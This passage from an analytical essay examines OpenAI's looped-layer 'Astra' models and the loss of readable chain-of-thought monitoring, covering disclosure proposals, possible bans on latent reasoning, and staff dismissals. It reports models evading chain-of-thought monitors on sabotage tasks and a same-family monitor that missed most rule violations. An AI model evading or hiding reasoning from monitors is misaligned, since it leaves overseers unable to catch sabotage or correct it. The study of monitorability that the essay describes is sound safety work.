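The disagreement is therefore partly about what to compare Astra with. Pachocki compares it with GPT-4, and by that standard the change is modest. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are thinking about later models, where a company that has learned to loop layers would only need to add more loops.

### What OpenAI gained from looping

Developers have commercial reasons to use looping. Kahn cites studies in which looping models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the price of AI. Looping can also save memory, and hiding some of the reasoning could make it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on Astra's output.

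However, none of these figures comes from Astra, and other evidence suggests that the gain may be small. Alexander asked Claude Fable to estimate the benefit in generations of models, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It estimated 0.03 generations for doubling a model's layers by looping and 0.25 for doubling them with new layers, because only new layers add room to store knowledge. This was a language model's guess, not a measurement, but the looping model that Geiping and colleagues trained also gave developers little reason to switch.

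Any judgment of OpenAI depends heavily on how much looping helped. If it contributed little, the company could have left it out and lost almost nothing. If it made the model much cheaper to run, a competitor that avoided it for safety reasons would have to charge more or accept lower profits.

It is also unclear why OpenAI didn't use more looping. Pachocki and his colleagues say they wanted to keep the reasoning legible. Alexander gives an explanation unrelated to safety. Each extra loop uses computing power that could otherwise go toward writing more reasoning, so for any given amount of computing power there is a best balance between the two. He infers that OpenAI found this balance at two to four loops. Both explanations could be true, but only the first would mean that the warnings had an effect.

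### A plan for disclosure

Outsiders could not check Pachocki's figure because OpenAI had never published GPT-4's depth. On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described how companies could make such claims checkable. The plan has three parts:

1. Companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, and an independent body verifies the figures.
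2. They publish their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, and give outside experts the unredacted results.
3. They publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more hidden reasoning.

The reports on depth would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that only employees use. Redwood Research includes prototypes because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before building a product on it. To protect trade secrets, the company could report depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth. Verifiers could check the reports without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures.

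Companies could measure how well their models perform without a chain of thought, either alongside depth or instead of it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models have usually gained 4 points on such a test for every 10 points of general capability. A new architecture that gained 9 points on the test for the same 10 points of general capability would be improving hidden reasoning disproportionately. The test would also detect improvements in hidden reasoning that a measure of depth would miss, which may be important for a model like Astra.

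Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose how their agents communicate. Two agents could exchange internal numbers instead of text, or keep shared memories in that form, with little change in either agent's depth.

The policy would define which architectures raise concern, state what evidence would show that one of them is safe to monitor, and explain how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research would like companies to say roughly what share of their computing power and research staff they devote to such architectures, so that outsiders can object before a company commits to one.

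The plan does not prohibit anything. A company could increase depth tenfold and still comply fully, as long as it reported the increase and published a policy that permits it. The plan would mainly make the debate happen earlier and with more facts. In the Astra case, the public learned about the architecture from an anonymous source two days before the release, when there was little left to decide.

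Some of this information may already reach a regulator in Europe. Constantin says that under the EU's code of practice, AI developers disclose monitorability in a filing to the EU's AI Office. That filing doesn't let independent researchers check the information.

### Restricting an architecture or requiring a result

Some researchers want binding commitments but disagree about what companies should commit to. The forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* had set out the main options by early August, before anyone reported on Astra's design.

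The discussion opens with a proposal that companies agree to use a model internally only if it fails to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers do their best to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any method the company uses in practice, including interpretability. This rule regulates the result, so it doesn't favor any design. Someone who believes that latent reasoning is safe because researchers will learn to read it would have to demonstrate this. A company that failed the test could improve its monitor or remove whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

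Another participant replied that such a rule would fail just when it was needed. By the time a company can test the finished model, many people have worked hard on it and want to release it. They will argue about whether the testers tried too hard or whether a patched monitor is now good enough, and the pressure will always favour release. Retraining the model with a different architecture is so expensive that the company would look for a partial fix. Tests also cover only misbehaviour people already know to look for, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal something nobody expected. This participant therefore wanted companies to promise not to train latent-reasoning models at all, preferably in addition to a rule about results.

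According to the original proposal, it would be easier to get an architecture removed once there was clear evidence against it. The reply was that the evidence might come too late, because a new architecture could speed up the growth of hidden reasoning without causing a visible jump. Suppose the longest problem a model can solve without writing grows by 20% per generation with the old architecture and 50% with the new one. After one generation the new architecture is ahead by 25%, which testers could easily mistake for noise. After four generations the difference is a factor of 2.4, but by then the company has built everything around the new design, an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

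A rule about depth would avoid this delay, because developers can calculate depth before training, as Sheffield and colleagues note. But a rule about architecture has to define what it forbids. One participant in the discussion thought "neuralese" was too vague a term to enforce consistently. Another replied that architectures with unbounded depth have a precise mathematical definition, so it would be feasible to ban at least those.

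Astra shows how much the choice of rule matters:

| Possible rule | Would it have stopped Astra? |
|---|---|
| No repeated layers | Yes, if The Information's report is right |
| No unbounded depth | No, if OpenAI loops only within each word |
| No more than twice GPT-4's depth | No, by Pachocki's account |
| No model that can carry out sophisticated sabotage unnoticed | Possibly, since it evaded monitors on some sabotage tasks |

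A ban on repeated layers would also not cover other ways the reasoning text can be lost. Kahn describes a method called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the user's request and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of what came between. A developer could presumably save a copy of the discarded text for overseers, but a rule that covers only repeated layers would not require it.

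The events of September support the participant who distrusted tests on finished models. OpenAI ran the tests, found that the model had become harder to monitor, published the result and released the model the same day. The evidence did not stop the release because the company believed that other safeguards made up for the decline. OpenAI had no rule against releasing a model in these circumstances, however, so the case doesn't show that such a rule would have failed.

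### October to December 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety department: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The 2025 paper on monitorability lists Korbak and Balesni as its first two authors. According to Understanding AI, Balesni said the three had been pressing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring, which meant talking to outside organisations every day. Korbak believed he was dismissed because of his warnings about monitorability.

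OpenAI denied this, saying that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust, and that its decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed that account in an open letter and denied rumours that they had given The Information its story. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, OpenAI lost three of the people who were arguing most directly for the readable design.

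In their letter, they argued that companies should not make changes that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. This request went beyond those in the 2025 paper and was close to a simple prohibition, the kind of request that had worked for the scientists who opposed mirror bacteria.

The decline continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

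A test of the new model by Britain's AI Security Institute complicates the case for readable reasoning. The institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The number of records is unknown and nobody has explained the result, though models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. If other monitors show the same effect, a readable design will reduce risk only when the reader is more sceptical than a model from the same family.

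Other researchers are trying to make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The method needs no monitor, which should make the model less likely to learn to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. The method might restore some of the monitorability a company loses through training, but they didn't report testing it on a model that repeats its layers.

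Legal scholars also joined the dispute. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI should not be made more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise, because systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

### How the four positions fare

The case best supports the view that performance decides which design developers adopt. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed a warning, and the company had helped found the industry group that repeated it, yet OpenAI apparently adopted the less readable design. It still called readable reasoning a core goal of its research. Three days after the release, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. One can conclude that a general commitment did not outweigh the advantage of a cheaper model without doubting his sincerity.

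If Pachocki is right about the limit on looping, safety arguments as well as performance affected how much looping OpenAI used, even though they didn't stop it from using the technique. For a risk that grows with depth, the amount of looping could matter more than whether a model uses it at all.

The dispute weakens the case for scepticism about foresight. The Forum described the problem seven months before The Information's report, and Korbak and colleagues described it more than a year before the report. They identified the right feature from how the architecture works, without waiting for a large model to cause harm. However, they predicted which design would be harder to monitor, not which would lead to a catastrophe. There is still no evidence that looping has caused any harm.

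The researchers' influence is harder to judge. Their push for monitorability tests probably made OpenAI more willing to publish an embarrassing result, and it gave critics an agreed standard to quote within hours of the leak. But they had not obtained a binding rule, and the Forum's escape clause left the decision to OpenAI.

The case offers little evidence for or against the view that people shouldn't advance any capability design, since OpenAI was trying to improve its product and nobody was promoting a safer substitute. Geiping and colleagues had published a working looping model in early 2025, but only OpenAI knows whether that helped it build Astra.

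Astra is also one model from one company, and no one can observe what OpenAI would have built if nobody had warned it. It might have used ten times as many loops, or the same number. The case is also unrepresentative because of how it came to light. If a research lead had quietly talked colleagues out of a looping model in 2025, there would have been no leak and no news story.
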